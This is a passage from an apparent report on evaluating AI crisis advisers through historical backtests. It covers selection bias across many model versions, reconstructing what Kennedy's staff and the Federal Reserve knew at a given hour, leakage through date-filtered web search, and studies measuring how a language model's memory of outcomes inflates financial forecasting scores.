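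1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68.

A developer who tests 20 versions of an adviser, none with any skill, has about two chances in three that at least one will get eight or more out of ten questions right. A buyer who knew about all 20 versions would have to require ten out of ten to keep the overall risk of a false success near 5 percent. With more crises, the chance that the best of the 20 versions reaches 80 percent falls to about 11 percent for 20 independent questions and about 1.4 percent for 30.

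Investors have faced this problem for decades. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how good the best of many worthless trading strategies will look. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary. After ten independent tries on a year of data, the best worthless strategy is expected to have a ratio of about 1.57, although its true ratio is zero. With two years of data, the best is expected to reach a ratio of 1 after only seven tries, and with five years, after 45. They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules. The best rule had a ratio of 1.27, and a standard significance test that ignored the search gave a chance of under 1 percent that its true ratio was below zero.

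Their main complaint is that researchers almost never report how many strategies they tried, so nobody can judge the winning strategy. They compare this to an old fraud. A swindler sends 1,024 people a forecast of next month's market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten months one person has received ten correct forecasts and may hand over his savings.

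The calculation assumes independent tries, but 20 versions of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so they may amount to fewer than 20 independent tries. A buyer should still ask how many versions were tried and what each one scored. The developer may not know how many there were if several teams have been adjusting the system against the same famous crises.

### Remedies and what they cost

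Testers can settle the sampling rule before they see any results. They might take every crisis and near crisis since 1945 in which at least one side had nuclear weapons, allow no more than two from any rivalry, draw 80 at random and set each as-of date on the third day. The choice of rule matters because Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found in simulations that rules for selecting cases differ greatly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions. The main drawback is the time needed, about three years for 80 case files if a historian spends two weeks on each. Some of the crises drawn will have closed or missing archives, and replacing them with better-documented ones would again favour famous crises, so testers should report every crisis they dropped and why. Geddes did not test Skocpol's theory on a random sample because it would have taken too much research. She still thinks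 hand-picked cases are good for working out details and suggesting ideas, and a tester could use Cuba for a rehearsal.

Small decisions inside obscure crises are an easier source of questions. *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979* (Leng 2006) covers 45 interstate crises, some with war and some without, and records each state's attempts to influence the others and the responses it got. Nearly every such move can become a question, such as whether a government will comply with a demand, ignore it or answer with a threat. Each question has an observed answer, and far fewer people have written about these moves than about the blockade. But questions from the same crisis are still correlated, and an adviser that is good at predicting replies to diplomatic notes may not be good at deciding whether to bomb missile sites.

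Another protection is to keep some crises secret and run only the final version of the adviser on them. This leaves fewer cases for development and makes the result hard for outsiders to check. Pozniak and Sania, who warn that test items can leak into training data, suggest expert review panels or secure facilities for sensitive tests. Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of held-back data in finance because researchers often had access to all of it, and because the method doesn't adjust for how many strategies they tried. If an adviser fails on the secret crises and its developer changes it and tries again, the developer has started using those crises for development. Testers would have to replace the set after a few uses, which means preparing more case files.

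The last remedy is to give human advisers the same questions as the system. Some crises are harder than others, and a paired comparison removes much of that variation. If only the system is right on 15 percent of questions and only the humans are right on 5 percent, detecting the difference takes about 155 independent questions. With separate sets of questions, it would take about 360 for each side. The comparison requires many hours of experts' time, and the experts must not know how the crises ended, which rules out Cuba but probably not Venezuela and Uruguay in 1976.

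Past governments are an easier comparison, and their leaders didn't know what would happen. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares language models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with states' actions in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015, using International Crisis Behavior data. Such a comparison can show whether a model acts like past governments, but not whether it acts well, because those governments were often wrong.

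Pairing doesn't make questions about the same crisis independent. The simplest safe analysis is to average each side's scores within a crisis and count the crises in which the system did better. If it did better in eight out of ten, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 0.055.

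## Rebuilding what the decision-makers knew

After choosing the crises, the tester has to write a case file for each one. History books are a poor source for these files because historians explain what happened using everything that has come out since. A tester who takes facts from a good history will bring in hindsight as well.

### An hour and a desk

A date alone is too coarse a cutoff for what decision-makers knew. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) show that the Fed's interest-rate committee met at 8:30 in the morning on Tuesday 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed’s struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014) reports that Bernanke came in late and told his colleagues that concern about AIG was growing. Late that afternoon the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market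 fund hit by Lehman's failure, announced that its shares had fallen below a dollar. In the evening the Fed announced its loan to AIG. A file labelled "16 September" could include both announcements, although nobody at the morning meeting knew of either.

Giving the adviser the afternoon's news would change its answers, because that news included the start of a run on money market funds. Thomas Hoenig, president of the Kansas City Fed, told the meeting that letting Lehman Brothers fail had been the right thing to do. Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed called it a calculated bet that would look much worse if those funds suffered a run, according to the public broadcaster WFSU (2014).

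The tester also has to choose whose knowledge to rebuild. At about 10 p.m. on 15 October 1962, a senior CIA official told McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, that photographs showed what looked like a missile site in Cuba. Kennedy didn't hear until the next morning. A file of what Kennedy knew that night would therefore have to leave out the discovery that set off the crisis, even though Bundy already knew about it.

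### When the news arrived

Documents should go into the file according to when someone in the government received them, not when someone wrote them or saw what they describe. An internal CIA review by Richard Lehman shows how far apart these dates can be. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, November 1962) traced when people in Cuba noticed things, when their reports reached Washington, and when the president heard.

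On 12 September an observer in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, and told an interrogator that the objects looked like SS-4s, a Soviet medium-range ballistic missile. On 17 September another observer saw a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal in western Cuba. Suppose the as-of date is 19 September, when the American intelligence agencies approved a formal estimate of the Soviet buildup. A tester who sorts reports by date of sighting will include both convoys, and any competent adviser will then warn of missiles. But the CIA did not circulate the first report until 21 September and did not receive the second until 27 September.

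| Evidence | Seen or photographed | In CIA hands | Reached Kennedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy in Havana with objects like SS-4s | 12 September | By 21 September | Probably about 9 October |
| Convoy heading for San Cristóbal | 17 September | 27 September | Probably about 9 October |
| Navy photographs of a ship carrying crated Soviet bombers | Late September | 10 October | 11 October |
| U-2 photographs of San Cristóbal | 14 October | 15 October | 16 October |

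Part of the delay came from the sources. Agents inside Cuba mostly had to send their reports in secret writing, and refugees had to leave the island before anyone could question them. The rest came from Washington. CIA analysts linked the two convoys and by 3 October had asked for photographs of the area around San Cristóbal, but they couldn't write about it in the regular intelligence publications because senior officials, fearing leaks, had banned items on offensive weapons in Cuba. The ban did not cover the President's Intelligence Checklist, the CIA's regular summary for Kennedy and a few others, but its writers drew their Cuban material from a daily summary that the ban did cover. The analysts also didn't know that the flights approved for September avoided San Cristóbal.

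A tester therefore needs to keep separate lists of what anyone in the government had collected, what had reached the leader, and what the leader and his advisers believed. An adviser given only the second list has the information Kennedy had. An adviser given the first has more than any one person had in 1962, but a real AI adviser might well have that much, because it could read every agency's raw reports in an afternoon. It makes sense to run the test both ways. If the adviser warns of missiles only when it has the first list, its advantage over Kennedy's staff comes from seeing more information rather than from better judgement.

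Even an inquiry written within weeks has to be read with some suspicion. In a covering note, Lehman mentioned his attempt "to write around the President's role" in the section on the publication ban, and asked whether it was proper to describe the CIA's quarrels with the Defense Intelligence Agency in a paper for outsiders. His dates are probably sound because they come from dated reports, but his account of who ordered the ban is weaker evidence.

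### Signals and noise

The usual way to build a case file is to gather the papers relevant to the crisis. This already introduces hindsight, because whoever selects the papers knows which ones turned out to matter. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, a history of the Japanese attack in 1941, distinguishes signals, the evidence that points to what an enemy is really going to do, from noise, the surrounding evidence that points elsewhere or nowhere. According to the publisher's summary, American agencies held many pieces of evidence pointing to the attack, but some were lost among signs of a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy kept still others from the people who needed them.

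Signals are easy to pick out after an attack because everyone knows what they pointed to. A tester who collects "the relevant papers" on Cuba uses the same hindsight by choosing papers relevant to missiles. In early September 1962, nobody in Washington knew that missiles would be the central issue.

Lehman's review shows how much noise there was. The CIA's files held 211 intelligence reports of missile activity in Cuba from before January 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. Between 31 May and 5 October 1962, the agency's photographic centre checked 138 reports against aerial photographs. Only three described missile activity that could not be linked to anti-aircraft or coastal defence missiles, and the photographs ruled out all three.

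We can work out roughly what this does to a reasonable reader. After 211 false reports in a row, Laplace's rule of succession (a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet) gives the next report a chance of

1 / (211 + 2) ≈ 0.5 percent

of being true. Suppose the Havana observer's description was so detailed that a real missile was 50 times as likely to produce it as a false alarm. The odds rise from 1 in 212 against to 50 in 212, which is a probability of about 19 percent. That is enough to justify sending an aircraft but not enough to justify telling the president that there are missiles in Cuba. The factor of 50 is made up, and the old record was a poor guide by September because Soviet ships were by then arriving in unprecedented numbers. Still, an adviser that sees the Havana report without the 211 false ones has no reason to start from half a percent, and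 will look much sharper than the analysts did.

Some of the noise had nothing to do with Cuba. On 30 August an American U-2 strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and on 8 September another U-2 was lost over China. Officials meeting at the White House on 10 September were reluctant to risk a third incident, so they approved routes that avoided the anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba, where the ballistic missiles were about to go. Soviet diplomats were also hinting at a confrontation over Berlin late in the year. A file about missiles in Cuba would leave out Sakhalin and Berlin, which would make the choice of routes look stupid.

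The best published collection of documents has the same fault. CIA's *Prelude to Crisis*, the opening part of a volume the agency's historians published in 1992, prints dated papers in order, as a tester would want. But of twelve consecutive documents dated from 12 to 20 September, ten are cables between John McCone, the CIA's director, and his deputy. McCone, who was on holiday on the French Riviera, suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were meant to hide something like medium-range missiles. Lehman found no other recorded dissent in Washington in the first half of September. An adviser given this selection will mostly read the correspondence of the one senior official who turned out to be right.

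A better rule is to collect everything from each source rather than select material by subject. The tester takes every complete issue of the Checklist from 1 July to the as-of date, including items on other countries, along with every estimate the agencies approved in that period and every paper on the agenda of the meetings the leader attended. The resulting file is long and mostly dull, as the real one was.

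### What Washington believed about Cuba

The estimate of 19 September belongs in the file even though it was wrong. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concluded that the main purpose of the Soviet shipments was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The agencies thought the Soviet Union might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines and more short-range missiles. They wrote that medium-range missiles would give it a considerable military advantage, but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show a far greater willingness to take risks. They thought a submarine base was more likely than medium-range missiles.

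The estimate was a serious judgement backed by reasons, including that the Soviet Union had not put such missiles even in its Eastern European satellites. A tester who removes it because it is misleading also removes the main obstacle Kennedy's advisers faced. Testing the adviser both with and without the estimate is also useful. If the adviser predicts missiles without the estimate but not with it, a leader should know that it defers to official opinion.

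Lehman thought the agencies could have done better with what they had. They expected a slow arms programme like earlier ones in Egypt and Iraq, although they had good evidence by then that the Cuban shipments were moving much faster. A month earlier, during Indonesia's dispute with the Dutch over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrol under nominal Indonesian command, which showed that Moscow would accept some risk of fighting an American ally. An adviser that put these facts together on 19 September and gave missiles a chance of, say, 25 percent would have deserved credit. But Lehman picked out the Indonesian case after the missiles were found, so a tester should include it only as one item among the rest of that summer's reporting.

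Other facts must stay out of the file because nobody in Washington knew them. On 18 September the Checklist reported to Kennedy that ships then at sea would raise the estimate of Soviet technicians in Cuba to about 4,200. American estimates during the crisis reached about 10,000. Historians now put the number of Soviet personnel at the height of the crisis at roughly 42,000. The figures refer to different weeks, so the gap is only partly error. But a file for October that includes the modern figure makes an invasion look far more dangerous than it looked to the officials planning one.

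Tactical nuclear weapons matter even more. Besides the missiles that could reach American cities, Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that they could have used against an invading army. Morgan recounts that this came out at a series of conferences, beginning in the late 1980s, where former American and Soviet officials compared memories. An adviser in October 1962 can fairly say that such weapons might be there, and that would be excellent advice, but the file it is given should not mention them.

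Whether a file should include the secret promise about Turkey depends on whose file it is as well as the time it covers. By the night of 27 October, the Kennedy brothers and a handful of advisers knew about the offer to withdraw the Jupiter missiles. Most of the executive committee did not, nor did the public or the Turkish government. Early books by Kennedy's associates hid the bargain, so a tester who relied on them would wrongly leave it out of even Kennedy's own file.

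### What the Fed believed on 16 September 2008

The papers for the Fed's meeting are easier to date, and they show how little the forecasts had changed by then. The staff's paper on policy options is dated 11 September and the New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), a briefing book with that bank's own forecast, is dated 12 September, both before the weekend when Lehman Brothers failed. According to *FOMC Minutes September 16th 2008* (2008), a summary by the Spanish bank BBVA, the staff had lowered its growth forecast for 2009 and expected growth slightly above the economy's long-run potential in 2010. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, told the meeting that her forecast was similar but that the risks were decidedly on the downside, as quoted in City AM's *What Fed chair Yellen was saying the day after Lehman went bust*.

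The presentation materials in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2008) include three draft announcements dated the day of the bankruptcy. One would have cut the interest rate from 2 percent to 1.75, another would have kept it at 2, and the third would have raised it to 2.25 because inflation might not fall as expected. The committee kept the rate at 2 percent and announced that weak growth and high inflation were both significant concerns. Bernanke told the meeting that policy was "looking actually pretty good".

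Anyone who knows what followed will find the third draft hard to believe. That makes it exactly the kind of paper that a tester writing a summary would drop. The same materials contain a useful yardstick for the adviser. Option prices up to 11 September made 2 percent the likeliest rate not only after this meeting but also after the next one, at the end of October. By then the Fed had cut to 1 percent. An adviser that saw the cuts coming would have beaten the market, although a fair comparison would have to give it only the news up to 11 September. (Two of the charts used data supplied by Lehman Brothers, which was bankrupt by the time the committee looked at them.)

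The Federal Reserve published *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee, September 16, 2008* (2008) on 7 October. The covering note includes a rare assurance that the minutes' description of the economy is based solely on the information the committee had at the time.

It doesn't cover the choice of which remarks to include, and the people who made that choice already knew about AIG and the run on money market funds. The full transcript, released only in February 2014, is the best evidence of what committee members believed. But if the as-of hour is 8:30 that morning, only the grader should see it, because nobody had spoken yet.

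### Figures that changed later

Economic statistics need the same care, because agencies revise them for years. The first official estimate, on 30 January 2009, showed American output falling at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the last quarter of 2008. The estimated rate of decline grew to 6.2 percent four weeks later and to 8.9 percent by the summer of 2011. Congress passed its $787 billion stimulus in mid-February 2009, between the first two estimates. If a tester sets the as-of date to mid-February 2009 but downloads the current figures, the adviser will see a much deeper slump than Congress saw, and will probably recommend a larger stimulus.

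Economists use the term "vintage" for the figures as they stood on a given day. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs an archive called ALFRED, where anyone can download a series as it stood on a past date, and the Philadelphia Fed keeps a similar collection with vintages going back to 1965. Using these vintages keeps later revisions out of the file given to the model, though the revised figures may still be in the model's weights.

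Revisions also change the verdict on past policy. Athanasios Orphanides showed this in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), using a well-known formula for interest rates, the Taylor rule:

*i* = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*

Here *i* is the recommended interest rate, π is inflation and *y* is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Suppose inflation is 2 percent and the central bank's staff think the gap is −1. The rule gives a rate of 3.5 percent. If statisticians later revise the gap to −4, the rule gives 2 percent, and a central bank that followed it perfectly now seems to have set rates 1.5 points too high. Orphanides found that the rule's recommendations based on the Fed's original figures differed considerably from those based on revised figures, and that revised data give a misleading picture of how the Fed had behaved.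 A grader who uses today's figures to judge an adviser's advice on interest rates will misjudge it in the same way.

Companies revise their figures too. Paleka and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer carry the original numbers. If an AI adviser were tested on whether Enron was financially sound in early 2001, the restated earnings in such a database would reveal the answer.

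### Searching the web as of a past date

Writing a file by hand is slow, so many testers let the system search the web and set the search engine to return only pages from before the as-of date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They ran the searches with the cutoff set to the day the question opened, and collected about 39,000 pages from Google and 34,000 from DuckDuckGo. A model then scored each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (directly reveals the answer).

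About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. For 71 percent of questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained enough to strongly infer the answer. For 41 percent on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer outright. The scoring seems good enough to support these figures. On 134 pages that people also labelled, the model gave the same score 76 percent of the time, and when it differed, it was usually off by one step.

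Some pages had been updated since their publication date. A missile database from 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023. Other pages showed an old article beside a list of new headlines. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date would have missed the later information. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which largely answers whether there would be one by 2024.

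To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave an open model from OpenAI 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no search results, 0.242 with only clean pages (about 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages that leaked strongly (about five per question). The drop would probably be smaller in an ordinary backtest, because every question here had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaking pages without the clean ones around them. Dozens of clean pages barely improved the score, which suggests that when a backtest reports a large gain from searching, someone should check for leaks first.

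Older cutoffs leaked more later information. With a 2021 cutoff, 46 percent of Google's pages contained such information, compared with 27 percent for a 2025 cutoff. A 2008 cutoff would presumably leak even more.

Removing every page that reveals later events would not be enough, because today's search engine ranks the remaining pages, and its ranking can reflect those events. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One prominent result was an article on how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless you know about the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world famous only with the pandemic. That result would give a hint to an adviser placed in 2018 that was only asking about a city of millions. Both results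 suggest that later events affected the ranking, but they don't prove it, because nobody can rerun the searches on the Google of that time for comparison.

Filters that remove articles that leak later events create another bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome before it was updated, so removing it takes out some of the noise that a forecaster at the time would have had to cope with. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored collection of pages from the period with a method that has no knowledge of later events, such as one that counts matching words and gives rarer words more weight. They admit that this method may return much worse results.

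Date filters are useless for Cuba, because there was no web in 1962. The tester has to work from scans, which can also reveal what happened. The CIA's copy of the September estimate is in a volume whose title page reads "CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis". That title reveals that the estimate was wrong before the adviser reaches the first conclusion. Testers should retype the documents, or at least remove covers, release stamps, editors' notes and file names. The adviser can also read a few hundred retyped documents in full, without a search engine to rank them.

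### What the file cannot contain

Some of what a leader knew is missing from the public record. Parts of Lehman's review are still blacked out in the copy the CIA released in 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Alternatives* (2008), the staff's policy paper of 11 September, comes with a notice that gaps and grey boxes mark where confidential passages were removed. In a banking crisis, confidential information about particular firms may be exactly what mattered.

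Conversations leave even less of a record. Kennedy secretly taped many of the executive committee's meetings, but on the evening of 27 October his brother Robert made the offer about Turkey to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in an office with no White House microphones. Both men wrote accounts of the meeting, but Robert's memoir is a poor substitute for a record. Morgan notes that he drafted it to help his presidential campaign and that Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, heavily edited it after Robert's death.

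Even transcripts of the taped meetings can be unreliable. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, listened to the recordings and reported many errors, some of which changed the meaning, in the transcripts that Ernest May and Philip Zelikow published in 1997. Scholars later published new transcripts, including those in Naftali and Zelikow's *John F. Kennedy*. The tapes are noisy and people talk over one another, so a tester who builds a question on one sentence should listen to the recording. Testers should also mark uncertain words in the file.

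When a page is missing from the record, it is better to write "one page missing" than to fill the gap with the most likely content, because the tester's idea of what is likely comes from knowing how the crisis ended. Where the gap seems important, the tester can write two versions of the missing page that point in different directions and run the adviser on each. If the adviser's recommendation changes, the surviving record can't support a score on that question.

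The other side's secrets should be kept separate most strictly. Morgan describes how the historian Serhii Plokhy used Soviet unit histories, officers' memoirs and Ukrainian records to fill in parts of the story still hidden in Moscow's archives. This material is excellent for an answer key but should be kept out of Kennedy's file. Ideally, different people should prepare the two, because someone who has just read where the warheads were will find it hard to write a neutral page about whether there were any. Kennedy and others at first suspected that Khrushchev wanted to trade the missiles for Berlin, an explanation that historians have since all but abandoned. The file should include that suspicion and the reasons people gave for it, without hinting that it was mistaken.

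## How much a remembered outcome inflates a score: evidence from financial backtests

A careful case file leaves out how the crisis ended, but the outcome is still in the model's weights. Most of the evidence on how much this training leakage inflates a score comes from finance. Since 2023, researchers have asked language models whether a news story is good or bad for a company's shares, then compared the answers with how the share price moved. This method yields tens of thousands of dated predictions, most of which can be checked within a day or so. The training cutoff separates predictions whose outcomes the model may have been trained on from those whose outcomes came later.

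*FINCOSMOS* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents on financial work, cites evidence that a model's effective knowledge cutoff can fall months before the date its developer reports. When it does, the model has no memory of some outcomes from before the reported date, so its scores before and after that date look more alike than they should.

### Headlines without names

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, whose training text ended in September 2021. They gave it headlines from January 2015 to December 2022 and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company. A simulated portfolio bought the shares after good news and bet against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They then repeated the test with the company's name and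 best-known products replaced by "Blahblahblah". If the model was remembering what the shares did next, hiding the name should have lowered the profits on headlines from before the September 2021 cutoff.

The profits went up instead. The table gives the average daily return in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent.

| Source of headlines | Name shown, before cutoff | Name hidden, before cutoff | Name shown, after cutoff | Name hidden, after cutoff |
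|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 25.1 | 31.0 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters | 10.7 | 13.8 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Glasserman and Lin describe a distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the news about it. One of their headlines reported that Pfizer would buy the drug company Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the company's name was visible and as good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent in the next trading period, but fell 15 percent when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have learned about the later fall in training and applied it to the wrong date. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports something similar in newer models, whose forecasts are worse when they confidently recall something false than when they recall nothing.

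With names showing, returns fell after the cutoff by 35 percent on one set of headlines and 43 percent on the other. The loss of look-ahead bias could explain this, but the later period may also have been harder to predict, because returns on the web headlines fell by 64 percent even with the names hidden. The later period was also short, at 314 trading days. We can't tell from these figures how much of the earlier profit came from memory.

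### Answers nobody could have given

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for answers that a model could not give without later knowledge. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the start of each call to Llama 2, a model from Meta, and asked it what risks the company would face in 2020, using only information available up to the call. In 6.8 percent of its answers, the model mentioned COVID-19, a name that did not exist when the calls took place.

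Companies sometimes worried about epidemics before 2020, so Sarkar and Vafa also gave the model earnings calls from 2018 and asked about risks in 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2 percent of those answers, compared with 8.0 percent for 2020. Mentions of supply chains were also more common in the answers about 2020. A supply-chain warning would be sensible for a manufacturer in 2019, so a reader of one such answer would have no reason to suspect hindsight.

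Their other test used elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Given biographies of the two main candidates, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time even in races decided by a margin of 0.5 to 2 percent, which should be close to coin tosses. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia that updates its pages after elections, so some of them may have hinted at the winner, a weakness the COVID-19 result doesn't have.

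Tests like these can prove leakage but can't rule it out. If an adviser placed in October 1962 recommends using the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, it is using later information. But it could avoid such anachronisms and still remember how the crisis ended.

### Exact figures from memory

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for the values of statistics, giving it little more than each statistic's name and a date. GPT-4o is an OpenAI model with a cutoff of October 2023.

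| What GPT-4o had to supply | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate in a given month | Off by 0.03 percentage points on average | Off by 0.26 points |
| Closing level of the S&P 500 share index on a given day | Off by 0.6 percent | Off by 17 percent |
| Direction of that day's change, judged from the level it gave | Right 81 percent of the time | Right 46 percent |
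| Month and year of a day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines | Right 90 percent of the time | Right 21 percent |

GPT-4o's memory was uneven and depended on what the question included. When asked for Apple's share price at the end of each month since 1990, it was off by 36 percent on average, and its figures moved in the right direction 73 percent of the time. That rose to 84 percent when the question included the previous two months' prices. With the same two prices, it got the direction right 56 percent of the time for months after its knowledge cutoff, though that figure comes from only ten months of answers. Background information can therefore bring out memories that a bare question misses, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat any test of memory as a lower bound on what the model remembers. A case file for a backtest contains far more background than two share prices, so it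 may bring out more of these memories.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, the answers of a model that has read the outcome carry no information about what the same model would have said if it had never read it. A right forecast may be recall, and a wrong one may be either a real forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) therefore tests models only on economic figures that agencies have not yet released.

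The proof is sound, but testers are usually willing to make some assumption, and a reasonable one is that memory helps a model most in the cases it remembers most about.

### A name and a date

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, built a test on that assumption. They used Llama 3.3, a later Meta model with a cutoff of December 2023. For each prediction they first sent a recall query containing only the company's name, its stock market symbol and a date. It asked whether the shares closed up or down that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it didn't recall. They then read off the probability that the model gave to each of the three permitted answers as its next word. They define lookahead propensity as

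*L* = P(up) + P(down).

*L* is near 1 when the model commits to a direction without any news, and near 0 when it answers "unknown".

On 28 July 2020 the photography company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients for COVID-19, and the next day its shares rose by about 318 percent. Given only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a tester shows this model the Kodak headline and it answers "good news", the tester can't tell whether the answer came from the headline or from memory of the jump.

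Kodak is an extreme case but not a rare one. Before the cutoff, *L* was at least 0.95 for about 23 percent of company-days, while for about 42 percent the model put almost all its probability on "unknown". In 2024, after the cutoff, *L* was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. This drop is good evidence that the query measures memory rather than a general willingness to guess.

Remembering an outcome doesn't prove that the model uses the memory when it reads a headline. To find out, Gao and colleagues had it classify 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (*S* = 1), neutral (0) or bad (−1), and fitted the equation

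*r* = *a* + *φS* + *ηL* + *δ*(*S* × *L*) + error.

Here *r* is the next day's return in percent, and *a* allows for differences between companies and between days. Each step in the headline signal, such as from neutral to good, goes with an extra return of *φ* + *δL*. If the model only reads the news, *δ* should be zero, because a headline would be equally informative whether or not the model remembers the day. The estimates were 0.141 for *φ* and 0.162 for *δ*, and chance would rarely produce a *δ* that large (its *t*-statistic was 3.64). A step in the signal therefore went with an extra return of 0.141 percent on days the model didn't remember (*L* = 0) and 0.303 percent on days it remembered fully (*L* = 1).

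A step was worth 0.21 percent without the memory terms and 0.141 percent with them. On these figures, about a third of the apparent skill depended on memory.

Part of that third may have another explanation. The days a model remembers best are the days that journalists wrote about most, and shares move more on those days. Even a reader with no memory of the outcomes would then seem to earn more from headlines when *L* is high. But the model's memory does contain information about returns. On the half of company-days with the highest *L*, the direction the model recalled predicted the return without any headline, though it did not on the other half. The estimate of *δ* also loses its significance in 2024, which is expected if memory is the cause, but by then *L* is so close to zero everywhere that there is almost no variation from which to estimate *δ*.

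The effect was smaller when Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 106,994 earnings calls, asking the model to predict how much each company would invest two quarters later. *L* was below 0.2 for 96 percent of the calls, presumably because few journalists report a company's quarterly investment. Raising *L* by one standard deviation strengthened the model's signal by 12 percent, compared with 32 percent for headlines.

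### Comparing before and after

Much simpler checks compare a system's profits before and after the cutoff, and several studies report that profits shrink when researchers remove knowledge of later events. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) reports that much of the models' extra return vanished under a testing framework called FINSABER. FINSABER also corrected for survivorship bias, the distortion from testing only on companies that still exist, so memory may account for only part of the drop. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trains separate models on text up to successive dates, found that training on later text improved return predictions in two families of models but not in a third, weaker one.

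A simple comparison of results before and after the cutoff can also miss the bias completely. In the headline test by Gao and colleagues, a step in the signal was worth 0.21 percent before the cutoff and 0.436 percent in 2024. Anyone comparing only those two numbers would conclude that memory had added nothing. Sarkar and Vafa had warned that this could happen whenever the later period is easier to predict.

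That warning also applies to the best evidence on the other side. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read earnings calls and estimate the chance that the ratings agency S&P would downgrade the company within a year. For the same set of companies, its estimates were no better before the cutoff than after it, and the result held when they shortened the horizon to three months. An ordinary company's downgrade gets far less coverage than Kodak's jump, so there may have been little to remember. But the test assumes that downgrades were equally predictable in both periods, which nobody can check.

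*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 AI trading systems and found that only 50 reported splitting their data by time, so that the test period came after the period used for development. Even a proper split doesn't keep information about the test period out of the underlying model's training data.

### What hiding the name costs

Hiding names is a popular remedy because it takes little effort and works with any model. (Some researchers instead try to cancel the memory while the model is writing its answer, as in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026).) But a name also carries legitimate information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people. For a shop chain close to bankruptcy this is another bad sign, while for a very profitable technology company it may show discipline. With the name and number hidden, both cases become "FIRM_1 announced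 it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

The loss of signal from hiding identifying details was measured on 2,488 calls from after the model's training cutoff, where it had no outcomes to remember. When the model read the original text, a one-standard-deviation rise in its estimate was associated with a 6.1-point rise in the chance of a downgrade. Hiding the details reduced this to 4.7 or 4.9 points, depending on the method, a loss of roughly a fifth. Restoring only the numbers, or only the names of people and organisations, recovered more of the signal than restoring only the places. The model was also asked to quote its evidence. About 41 percent of the loss arose because it no longer cited the same passage, and the rest because it judged the same passage differently.

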